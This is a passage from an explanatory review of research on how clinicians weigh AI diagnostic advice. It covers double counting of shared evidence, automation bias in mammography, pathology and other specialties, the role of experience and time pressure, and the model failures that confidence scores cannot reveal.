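| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

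Every median is too high, and most of the error comes from the starting probabilities in the first column. To separate a bad starting point from a bad update, the researchers calculated the likelihood ratio each respondent had implicitly used, which is the factor by which a finding multiplies the odds of disease. For a positive urine culture, the median respondent multiplied the odds by 9.0, which matches the literature, but had started from a probability at least 20 times too high. For a positive exercise test, the update was also wrong, because respondents multiplied the odds by 21 when the evidence supports a factor between 2.0 and 2.7. A clear mammogram should have cut the odds of cancer to a quarter or less, but the median respondent left them unchanged.

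Written scenarios may exaggerate the problem. Morgan and colleagues suspect that many practitioners don't think in terms of probability, so a doctor who writes "80%" may mean little more than "I would treat this". Consistent with this, 72.5% of respondents said they would prescribe antibiotics for pneumonia even after a negative X-ray. But a doctor who doesn't think in probabilities is still poorly prepared for software that gives her a percentage.

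### Adding up two opinions

Suppose that 20% of patients who get a certain scan have a particular disease. A radiologist reads one patient's scan and estimates a 70% probability of disease. A model analyses the same scan and also gives 70%. What probability should she now assign?

The answer depends on how far the two opinions rest on the same information. The odds start at 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25, and a probability of 70% corresponds to odds of about 2.33, so each opinion multiplies the starting odds by about 9.3. If the opinions are independent pieces of evidence, both factors apply. The odds become 0.25 × 9.3 × 9.3, or about 22, and the probability is about 96%. The general rule is:

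combined odds = clinician's odds × model's odds ÷ base-rate odds

The division is there because both opinions already include the base rate, which should count only once.

The two estimates are independent only if, among patients who have the disease, a high estimate from the radiologist does not make a high estimate from the model more likely, and the same is true among patients who do not have it. Two readings of one image will rarely meet this condition. An old scar that looks like a tumour to the radiologist, for example, may well get a high score from the model too.

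At the other extreme, the model may have detected only what the radiologist already saw. Its 70% then adds no evidence, and she should stay at 70%. If she multiplies the odds, she counts the same shadow twice and becomes far too sure. Most real cases fall between these extremes. For example, if the model's output, given her own reading, justifies multiplying the odds by 3, they rise from 2.33 to 7 and the probability rises to about 88%.

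Double counting can even push an estimate in the wrong direction. If the radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%, and the model gives 30%, the formula for independent opinions raises her estimate to 63%, because 30% is above the base rate of 20% and so counts as evidence of disease. But suppose that, among patients with that kind of shadow, the model usually gives 60% to those who have the disease and 30% to those who don't. Since she has already seen the shadow, the model's 30% is then a reason to lower her estimate.

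Clinicians cannot calculate exactly how to combine their own judgement with a model's probability, because they are not told how much their reading overlaps with the model's. The useful comparison is between what they do and what someone who knew the full overlap would do.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) study that comparison in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an economics paper first circulated in 2023. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 academic model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image to give a probability for each of a range of findings.

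The researchers varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities with each X-ray, and whether they saw the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The radiologists used a slider to report a probability for each finding, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

The experiment had three versions. In the largest, 159 radiologists assessed different patients under each condition, so no one saw a patient twice. In another, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget their earlier assessments. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Only the last two versions show how seeing the AI's probability changed a radiologist's opinion of a particular patient.

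Five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York set the benchmark by reading every case with its clinical history. The researchers counted a finding as present if the panel's average probability was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this study therefore means agreement with specialists, who can be wrong. Most of the findings have no definitive test, however, and the main results held when the researchers set the benchmark in other ways or kept only the cases where the panel clearly leaned towards present or absent.

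The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the central chest. The AI had an AUROC of 0.85 on these findings, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's probability would have reached 0.88, so the radiologists' readings contained useful information that the AI's probability did not.

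In practice the AI did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average, whereas the clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the benchmark. The radiologists had not ignored the AI, since seeing its probabilities reduced the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. They also took about 4% longer with the AI.

The average effect was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Seeing the AI's probability made radiologists more accurate when it was near zero and less accurate when it was in the middle of the scale. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but it harmed those who had been confident, and usually right, that a finding was absent. A perfect reasoner would not lose accuracy on average from extra information, because she could give a vague output little weight.

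### Too little weight, counted twice

To explain the losses, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the radiologists' answers:

log odds with AI = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log odds without AI

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition, so b and d are the weights the radiologist gives to the AI and to her own opinion. A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and adjusts the AI's likelihood ratio for what she already knows. The researchers compared versions of the formula with and without that adjustment.

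The version that fitted best made no allowance for overlap, as if the radiologists had treated the AI's output as independent evidence. In that version b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. With these weights, an output that should multiply the odds by 9.3 if independent would multiply them by only about 1.8. In the earlier example, a radiologist at 70% would move to about 79% when the model also gives 70%. That is far too low if the evidence is independent and too high if it is wholly shared.

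A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight but otherwise reasons correctly adjusts her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. When the AI changes her decision, it changes it for the better. Of the two errors, only double counting can explain why the AI made some readings worse. The researchers calculated that in 22.5% of the assessments, a radiologist who double counted would adjust her estimate in the opposite direction from a perfect reasoner. Radiologists did become less accurate in these cases. Their average distance from the benchmark grew by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas correct use of the AI would have reduced it by 0.085.

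The pattern also appears in the raw answers. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their estimates on average, whereas a perfect reasoner would have lowered them. This is the error from the example of the suspicious shadow and the 30%. Radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI's probability was near zero, which does not fit the alternative explanation that fear of being sued makes them willing to add findings but not to rule them out.

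The finding that uncertain AI outputs reduced accuracy comes directly from randomised comparisons, but the evidence for the two errors depends on modelling. The underweighting appears in all three versions of the formula that the researchers report, but its size varies, and b rises to 0.53 in the version that allows most fully for overlap. The evidence for double counting comes from a comparison of models that the researchers had not registered in advance. They also could not observe what each radiologist had noticed on the image, so they inferred it from the probabilities she gave without AI.

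A lack of basic instruction doesn't obviously explain this either. Before they began, the radiologists were told how the AI had been built, how well it performed, and that it used only the X-ray. They also looked at 50 example patients with the AI's outputs and had to pass a comprehension test. In two versions of the experiment, the researchers randomly offered some of them a cash bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference.

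Agarwal and colleagues use the term "automation neglect" for giving the AI less weight than one's own opinion. Their results suggest that this is not simply stubbornness, because the AI still misled radiologists in particular cases, even though they underweighted it on average. Telling them to trust it more would bring their estimates closer to the AI's when it is confident and correct, but would also make the double counting worse.

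The researchers conclude that if radiologists cannot properly combine their own judgement with the AI's prediction, a hospital might do better to divide the patients, leaving some to the AI alone and others to a radiologist who does not see its output. In their simulation for airspace opacity, very few cases went to a radiologist with AI assistance. Even when the simulation gave missed diagnoses a very heavy weight, radiologists read only 51% of cases, most of them unaided. The simulation considers one finding at a time and assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment, although a radiologist who knew that the AI had already taken the easy patients might read the rest differently. The results also depend on the AI model, and newer models may differ from CheXpert in accuracy and in how far their mistakes overlap with a radiologist's.

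### Who gains from the advice

In the same experiment, 48% of the radiologists were more accurate on the two main findings with the AI than without it. A hospital would like to know in advance which radiologists will improve. Weaker radiologists might be expected to gain more, since they have more to learn from the AI.

This guess is hard to test because a radiologist who has an unlucky run of cases without AI will look weak, and if she then does better on the assisted cases by chance, the AI will seem to have helped her. Researchers can avoid this error by measuring skill on one set of patients and improvement on another. Yu and colleagues did so in 2024 with 140 of the radiologists and found that unassisted performance did not consistently predict who benefited, as Martin (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*. Agarwal and colleagues add that experience did not reliably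 predict it either.

Another candidate is how well people know their own limits. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. They asked 732 members of the public to look at 160 photographs of faces and estimate the probability that each person was over 21. They randomly chose 493 of the participants to see an AI's probability for half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and participants knew that it was better than average.

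Access to the AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. People who were less accurate on their own gained more. Among people of equal accuracy, those who were better calibrated gained more, by 1.4 points for each standard deviation of calibration. This seems to be because overconfident people lost out mainly on photographs where the AI was right, by overriding it, and underconfident people lost out mainly where it was wrong, by following it. Most participants (79.5%) were overconfident, and 68% of those with the AI did worse than they would have by copying it every time.

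Caplin and colleagues measured calibration by comparing each person's average confidence with the share of answers that person got right. As with the language models described earlier, a good result does not mean that someone knows which of their answers to doubt.

Martin, a co-author of that study, applied the same measures to all 227 radiologists and 15 findings. Average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. (Agarwal and colleagues, who found no average benefit, concentrated on two findings and on the stated probabilities, where Martin counted each finding simply as right or wrong.) When he considered skill and calibration together, the results resembled those for the photographs:

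| Radiologists who were one standard deviation higher in | Change in the gain from AI, considered alone | Change in the gain, considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | −0.34 points (p = 0.052) | −0.69 points (p = 0.005) |
| Calibration | −0.01 points (p = 0.96) | +0.49 points (p = 0.026) |

The jump between the two columns occurs because more accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated. Accuracy was associated with smaller gains from the AI and calibration with larger ones, so each association partly hid the other. An extra 0.49 points is only about 5 more correct assessments in 1,000, but it is nearly as large as the average gain from the AI.

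This is much weaker evidence than the p-values suggest. Martin did not register the analysis in advance. In a subsample of 140 radiologists that may correspond to Yu's, neither association is statistically significant. The association with calibration is also not significant when he includes only readings with a clinical history, which radiologists normally have, or when he replaces the measure with an expected calibration error like the one described earlier. The estimates are all in the same direction, so the association may be real, but the data do not establish it. The reanalysis is also not an independent replication, because it uses data from the experiment that Yu and colleagues already analysed.

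Both studies also leave open whether better calibration *causes* larger gains. Caplin and colleagues randomised access to the AI, so the average benefit of 6.9 points is a causal result, but they did not randomise calibration. Well-calibrated people may also be more careful or more comfortable with percentages, and those traits could explain why they use the AI better. Caplin and colleagues estimate that if everyone were perfectly calibrated, AI would reduce the gap between strong and weak performers by 61% instead of 34%, but this assumes that calibration itself causes the larger gains. To test that, researchers would have to train some people's calibration and see whether they then use the AI better.

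### Having the software do the arithmetic

Another approach is to have the computer do the multiplication, without trying to change clinicians' habits. *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a registered trial at the University of California, San Francisco (NCT07457840), will test this with about 100 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners.

Each participant will read eight invented cases of chest pain or breathlessness, estimate the probability of five possible diagnoses from the history alone, and then revise those estimates after seeing an AI output. The output will be either an ordinary predicted probability or a post-test probability that the software has already updated with a likelihood ratio, and it will come with or without a 95% confidence interval. Every participant will see all four combinations. Half of each participant's cases will have deliberately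 misleading predictions, so the researchers can check whether any of these formats helps people recover from bad advice. They calculate that 100 participants would give about an 86% chance of detecting the effects they consider plausible, if unaided accuracy is around 70%. In May 2026 the trial's entry listed it as not yet accepting participants and gave no results.

Automatic updating would remove the kind of error that Casscells and colleagues found, but its results would still depend on the numbers entered. Morgan's median respondent put the probability of pneumonia at 80% before the X-ray. Correctly updating that estimate with the published likelihood ratio of 2.6 would give 91% after a positive result, when the evidence supports 46% to 65%. The software could also repeat the radiologists' error of double counting, if a hospital's model had learned from the same history that the doctor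 used for her estimate and the software multiplied the two. A likelihood ratio that allowed for the overlap would avoid this, but to calculate one, the developers would need data on what clinicians conclude before they see the model's output.

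## How wrong advice changes diagnoses

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI too little weight on average, yet some of its outputs still made their readings worse. Because that average combines right and wrong outputs, researchers who want to measure the effect of wrong advice have to examine the cases where the AI was wrong separately. Ideally, they would also compare the clinicians' diagnoses in those cases with the ones the same clinicians make without advice.

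Wrong advice could do harm at several points. Suppose that software marks a harmless patch of tissue on a mammogram and misses a small cancer elsewhere in the breast. The mark draws the radiologist's attention to the patch, and the software's assessment of it becomes the starting point for her own. She may then stop searching before she reaches the cancer. If her assessment matches the software's, she will probably also feel surer than she would have alone, and so be less likely to look again. Experiments directly support some of these steps, but others are inferences from people's final diagnoses.

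### Wrong categories on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category. Next to each mammogram, they saw a category that they believed came from a new AI product. The product did not exist, and the researchers had chosen the categories. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

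| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Each radiologist saw only 12 wrong suggestions, so 19.8% means two or three correct ratings and 45.5% means five or six.

The gap between the columns is larger than the harm done by wrong suggestions, because the study compared them with right suggestions and not with unaided reading. If inexperienced radiologists working alone would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly, for example, wrong suggestions would have lowered their accuracy by 45 percentage points, and right suggestions would have raised it by the other 15. The two columns also come from different mammograms, which may not have been equally hard. Even when the suggestion was right, the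 radiologists chose another category about a fifth of the time, so they were not simply copying it.

Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow an AI suggestion that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary tests in a clinic. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced radiologists. The inexperienced radiologists were also less confident in their own ratings, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. This may be why they deferred to the AI, but the experiment did not test it.

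Sánchez points out that the readings had no consequences for patients, and that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of software in clinical use. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists at every level can follow wrong advice, but it doesn't reliably show how often they do so in practice.

### Cancers that the software missed

Dratsch's radiologists always had a suggested category to accept or reject. Detection software often marks nothing, and a reader can then miss an unmarked cancer, which is an omission error. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The study came from Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham and appeared in the journal *Radiology* in July 2026. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and the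 same 60 six weeks later with commercial software from Lunit, which marked any region that it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers deliberately included many of the software's errors, with 14 cases in which it missed the cancer and another 14 in which it raised a false alarm.

On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it (p = 0.002), so a typical reader found about 10 of these cancers alone and five or six with the software. Alberdi's definition of automation bias requires this comparison with unaided reading. The unaided result also shows that most of these cancers were visible to readers.

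False alarms, however, fell with AI. Median specificity on those 14 cases rose from 21% to 39% (p = 0.004), whereas automation bias would lead readers to recall more healthy women. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software placed three marks, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the 10 readers marked something for recall when reading it alone, but only two did with the AI. A score of 35% may have reassured readers about a feature that had worried them, and similar reassurance could explain the rise in specificity.

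The readers may also have been less inclined to recall anyone the second time, which would raise specificity and lower sensitivity together. Everyone read without AI first, so the comparison on these two groups of cases cannot rule this out. If it happened, the software caused less than the full 32-point fall in sensitivity.

The eye-tracking results only weakly support an explanation based on attention. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with AI and 0.47 without, or 11 rather than about 12 over a 25-second reading. On the false alarms, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers put less effort into searching when the software failed to highlight the right area, and their observation that correct suggestions did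 not change how readers looked at the images.

These differences are statistically significant, but one fewer fixation is a small change compared with four or five more missed cancers out of 14. A rate for the whole reading also does not show whether a reader never looked at the tumour or looked at it and dismissed it.

Earlier CAD software is a precedent for these worries. Pesapane recounts that after its wide adoption in the United States, studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. Imaging Technology News (2023) reports that several studies found it could make radiologists perform worse. People usually blame the technology. Pesapane and his co-authors, who ran the 2026 experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, suggest that readers also relied too much on the marks or changed correct first impressions. This explanation was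 made in hindsight and does not show how much each cause contributed.

Newer software has a better record in screening. In MASAI, the large Swedish trial mentioned earlier, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or in the standard way. Sánchez reports that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were diagnosed between screening rounds in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the standard group. If radiologists had often overlooked cancers that the software missed, the AI group should have had more cancers diagnosed between rounds, unless the additional cancers they found with the software's help offset those omissions. Some readers may therefore still have made omission errors.

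### Attention, starting points and confidence

Better evidence about attention comes from an experiment in which the software was mostly helpful. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, the radiologists looked at the cancer for 5.4 seconds on average instead of 4.4, and their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. There was no evidence that they looked at the cancer any sooner. The software's marks therefore seem to have affected how long the radiologists looked at the cancer more than how soon they first looked at it.

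The radiologists' AUROC rose from 0.93 to 0.97, so a narrower search did no harm overall. But if the software misses a cancer, the tumour lies in the part of the breast that now gets less attention. This plausibly causes some omission errors, though neither eye-tracking experiment demonstrates it. Radiologists can miss conspicuous things when they are concentrating on something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists did not notice it. The experiment did not involve AI, and the radiologists were looking for nodules rather than following a mark.

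Advice can also change a judgement through anchoring, in which people start from an initial value and do not move far enough away from it. This can happen without software. Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022) found in *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making* that radiologists can overlook breast cancers when they have earlier diagnostic information about the patient.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured on a continuous scale how much AI advice shifted experts' estimates. In the study, 28 pathology experts, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Laboratories need this estimate because a DNA test on a sample with too few tumour cells may give a false negative. The experts first worked without AI, then estimated the same images again two weeks later with an AI's estimate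 on the screen. The AI was a working model that was very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts each expert's second estimate from her first estimate and the AI's figure. Over all the images, her own estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Where the AI was further from the truth than she had been, the formula was approximately:

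estimate with AI = 2.2 + 0.64 × own first estimate + 0.30 × AI's estimate

Suppose 30% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, and a pathologist correctly estimates 30% before seeing an AI estimate of 10%. The formula predicts that she will revise her answer to about 24%, still much closer to her first estimate than to the AI's. But one common sequencing method needs at least 25% tumour cells, so even a partial shift towards the AI's wrong estimate would lead her to judge a suitable sample unsuitable for that method.

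Moving towards advice can be reasonable. Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that a rational person would go about halfway towards well-meant, independent advice. With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. When the AI was closer to the truth than the expert had been, the experts gave its advice a weight of 0.74, so they may have been somewhat able to tell good advice from bad.

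But part of that apparent skill may be luck, as with the radiologists who looked weak after an unlucky run of cases. The researchers sorted the advice by comparing it with each expert's first estimate, so an expert who improved on an unusually poor first estimate would seem to have accepted good advice, even if they would have improved without it. Nobody in the experiment repeated the task without AI, so the size of this effect is unknown.

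The evidence that advice shortens the search is mixed. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, gave nine radiologists 20 brain scans to check for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with commercial software and once without, at least four weeks apart. With the software, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds, with decreases at every level of experience. Many radiologists said they trusted the manufacturer to have tuned the software for sensitivity and worried little about what it might miss.

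The readers missed fewer aneurysms despite reading faster, with sensitivity rising from 88% to 97%. However, the researchers did not test aneurysms that the software had missed, when a shorter search would be most dangerous. In mammography, Gommers and colleagues found no significant change in reading time (29.4 seconds without AI and 30.8 with it). In the Nottingham experiment, readings with four or more marks took a median of 34 seconds, compared with 25 for those with none. Marks can therefore lengthen a reading by giving the radiologist more to examine, even if she searches less of the image unprompted.

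Advice seems to make people more confident, whether or not it makes them right. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 endoscopists who watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The endoscopists judged some of the videos first without AI and then with it, and rated their confidence from 0 to 9. Their average confidence rose from 3.4 to 4.2 when they changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one, and from 2.8 to 3.8 when they changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one. The second increase could be due to chance, as there were only 31 such changes (p = 0.10), but there is no sign that the endoscopists felt less sure when they switched to a wrong diagnosis. They judged other videos first with AI and then without it, and losing the AI lowered their confidence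 but not their accuracy.

The pathology experts also became more confident with AI (3.6 on a scale of 1 to 5, up from 3.3), and those who were more confident with it stayed closer to its figures. But matching the AI's figures may have made them more confident, rather than the other way round. None of these experiments tested the last step in the sequence, so it is only an inference that added confidence stops someone from checking again.

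### What each experiment counted as automation bias

The experiments give very different rates of automation bias, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Fewer correct ratings with a wrong suggestion than with a right one | 37 to 60 points fewer, depending on experience |
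| Taib and colleagues, mammograms | Lower sensitivity with AI than without it, on cancers the AI missed | 32 points lower |
| Rosbach and colleagues, tumour cells | Right alone but wrong with wrong AI advice, as a share of all estimates made with AI | 38 of 560 (7%) |
| Kim and colleagues, aneurysms | Higher suspicion with AI than without it, at the site of a false alarm | Ratings of "certainly no aneurysm" fell from 56 of 90 to 40 of 90 |
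| Roser and colleagues, Barrett's oesophagus | A right diagnosis changed to a wrong one after wrong AI advice, as a share of all changes | 20 of 122 (16%) |

The rate of harmful changes in the Barrett's results depends on which decisions are counted. The 20 harmful changes were 1.9% of the endoscopists' 1,034 decisions. But a harmful change was possible in only 70 of those decisions, where the endoscopist was right at first and the AI was wrong. The endoscopists gave up their right answer in 20 of the 70, or 29%. The 1.9% figure is useful for estimating the overall damage from this particular AI, while the 29% figure is a better measure of how endoscopists respond when it is wrong.

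Endoscopists also switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one in 11 of the 640 decisions (1.7%) where the AI agreed with them, which gives an idea of how often people change their minds for no particular reason. The AI probably erred on harder videos, where people waver more, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 1.7% and 29%. The endoscopists also kept a wrong diagnosis in 154 decisions where the AI had the right one.

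The 7% in the pathology experiment is also a share of all decisions, including those where the AI was right. Rosbach and colleagues note that it falls within the range of 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other branches of medicine, and they take this as a sign that the bias is fairly stable across settings. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the rate depends on how often the AI is wrong. Some of the 38 reversals may also be ordinary variation between estimates made two weeks apart, especially where the first estimate was close to 25%.

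In the same data, correct advice moved the experts from the wrong side of the 25% threshold to the right side 29 times, fewer than the 38 harmful reversals. The AI reduced the experts' average error but left them with fewer correct decisions at this threshold.

In Pesapane's experiment, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's recommendation first, they followed it in 65 of 180 altered cases (36%). When they saw it after making their own assessment, they changed a correct answer towards it in 61 of 180 (34%). Because the two rates are so similar, anchoring on an AI answer seen first is unlikely to explain all of these errors.

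It is also unclear how much these effects depend on the advice coming from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. In breast screening, where two readers usually assess each mammogram, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers were more willing to overturn a wrong first opinion from an AI than one from a colleague, and their odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high. Overall accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. Most experiments on automation bias have no human adviser for comparison, so they show how people respond to wrong advice but not whether they defer to machines in particular.

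### What experience protects against

Experience protected readers most clearly in the aneurysm experiment, which tested false alarms. Three inexperienced radiologists, with at most a year in neuroradiology, rated 19 of 30 false-alarm sites "certainly no aneurysm" when they read alone, but only 7 with the AI. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 sites with the AI, compared with 9 alone. Moderately experienced radiologists gave the "certainly no aneurysm" rating to 18 sites alone and 14 with the AI, a change that could be due to chance. Very experienced neuroradiologists gave it to 19 both times. Each group had only three readers, so the exact numbers mean little, but the trend matches the one Dratsch and colleagues found for suggestions that were too high.

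Doubt alone does not explain who was susceptible, because most of the ratings that rose with the AI were for arteries that the same reader had confidently called normal without it. Kim and colleagues found that the false alarms were harmless features such as a loop in a vessel or a small widening where a branch begins. A neuroradiologist has seen many of these and can recognise one when the software marks it, but a first-year resident may have no better explanation for it than the abnormality the software flagged.

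Such knowledge is less useful when the software marks nothing, because nothing prompts the radiologist to apply it. The Nottingham readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, handled the false alarms better with the AI than without it, but they found far fewer of the cancers that it missed. This suggests that experience protects better against commission errors than against omission errors, though the inference draws on separate experiments, none of which compared novices and experts on both kinds of error.

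Wrong advice can mislead experts too. In the Barrett's experiment, when the endoscopists were right and the AI was wrong, the four experts gave up their answer in 5 of 18 decisions (28%), and the 18 non-experts did so in 15 of 52 (29%). These numbers are too small to rule out a difference, but they do not show that experience helped. In Pesapane's experiment, where each group had only two radiologists, the least experienced followed wrong advice in 41.7% of cases when they saw it first, and the most experienced did so in 30.0%. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students with an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations. Its feedback did not benefit either group on the examinations that it got wrong. Wrong advice from an LLM also misled physicians who had taken a course on AI.

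Experience may protect against wrong advice partly because experienced clinicians rely less on all advice, good or bad. In the pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues scored reliance from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure). The score fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. Greater confidence in one's own unaided estimate also lowered the score, but by less. The score does not distinguish right advice from wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that experienced pathologists may also make too little use of accurate advice.

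Inexperienced clinicians can also benefit the most from AI. In the aneurysm experiment, the three novices found 69% of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with the AI. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although that change was not statistically significant. Withholding the software from them because they were easily misled would have led to more missed aneurysms on these scans.

### Time pressure

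Time pressure should make automation bias worse, because checking advice takes time. Rosbach and colleagues tested this by giving the experts only 10 seconds for half of the images, with a countdown on the screen. Reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). There were 19 harmful reversals in each condition, but the errors in them were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points against 19.4. The researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. However, with so few cases and such varied errors, this difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence for increased reliance is stronger.

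Relying more on the AI under time pressure may have been sensible. Without AI, the time limit raised the experts' average error by 1.7 points, from 13.6 to 15.3. With AI, the error rose by only 0.5 points, from 11.7 to 12.2, although the experiment was too small to show that the AI reduced the effect of the time limit. An expert with 10 seconds to decide has good reason to rely on an AI that is usually closer to the truth, but will be further off when the AI is wrong.

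Earlier experiments outside medicine have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely on automation more or less. Rosbach and colleagues point out that a countdown is an imperfect imitation of a busy laboratory, because pathologists are usually short of time when they have too many samples, not because each one is timed. A pathologist with many samples can choose which to hurry, and might well hurry those where the AI's figure looks plausible, including some where it is wrong. An experiment with a fixed time limit for every image cannot show whether this happens.

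## Whether clinicians notice that a model is failing

A clinician can catch a wrong output by working out the right answer herself, or by noticing that the model is unreliable for her patient, for instance because it was trained on adults and the patient is a child. Such unreliability is reason enough to set the advice aside, even before she knows the diagnosis. How easily she can notice it depends on the kind of failure and on what the software shows her.

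### Failures that a confidence score can and cannot reveal

Dataset shift occurs when a model is used with patients or equipment unlike those used to develop it. *Artificial intelligence for detecting acute heart failure on chest CT* tested a model on a new group of patients who had arrived at hospital short of breath. The model ranked them well, with AUROCs from 0.91 to 0.96, but its probabilities did not closely match the patients' actual diagnoses. A doctor could not have seen this from any single score, because "70%" looks the same whether or not it is accurate. Some shifts can be detected from individual cases. For example, if a new scanner produces unusually grainy images, the models in an ensemble may give conflicting predictions. A change in the base rate gives no such sign because each patient still looks familiar, although a hospital that knows the new rate can sometimes correct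 for it.

A model can also rely on an irrelevant or misleading cue that happened to predict the outcome in its training data. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care that treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. The visit mostly shows that somebody already expects a death, so if priests began to visit every patient, the predictions would go wrong. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* gives a more dangerous example, in which a model learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma had survived more often, but only because doctors had sent them to intensive care for aggressive treatment. A doctor who used the model to decide whom to treat at home might send away the patients who most needed hospital care. Confidence scores don't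 help clinicians notice this kind of error, because a strong cue makes the model more confident, and the models in an ensemble trained on the same records would learn the same cue and make matching predictions.

Other errors mainly affect one group of patients. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a model that predicts death within 14 days, developed using records from 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in the Toronto area. Its AUROC was 0.86 for patients with circulatory diseases, 0.77 for those with tumours, and 0.75 for a mostly palliative group. The researchers found these gaps by comparing thousands of patients, which a doctor on a ward cannot do from memory. Doctors might have got a hint from the confidence scores if the model had predicted risks closer to the average for patients it could not rank well.

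A model's probabilities would not reveal that its training records were biased. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist quoted in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, imagines a dataset in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on it could learn that being female lowers the risk of heart failure. Its probabilities would match the recorded diagnoses, so even a calibration check on women alone would miss the bias.

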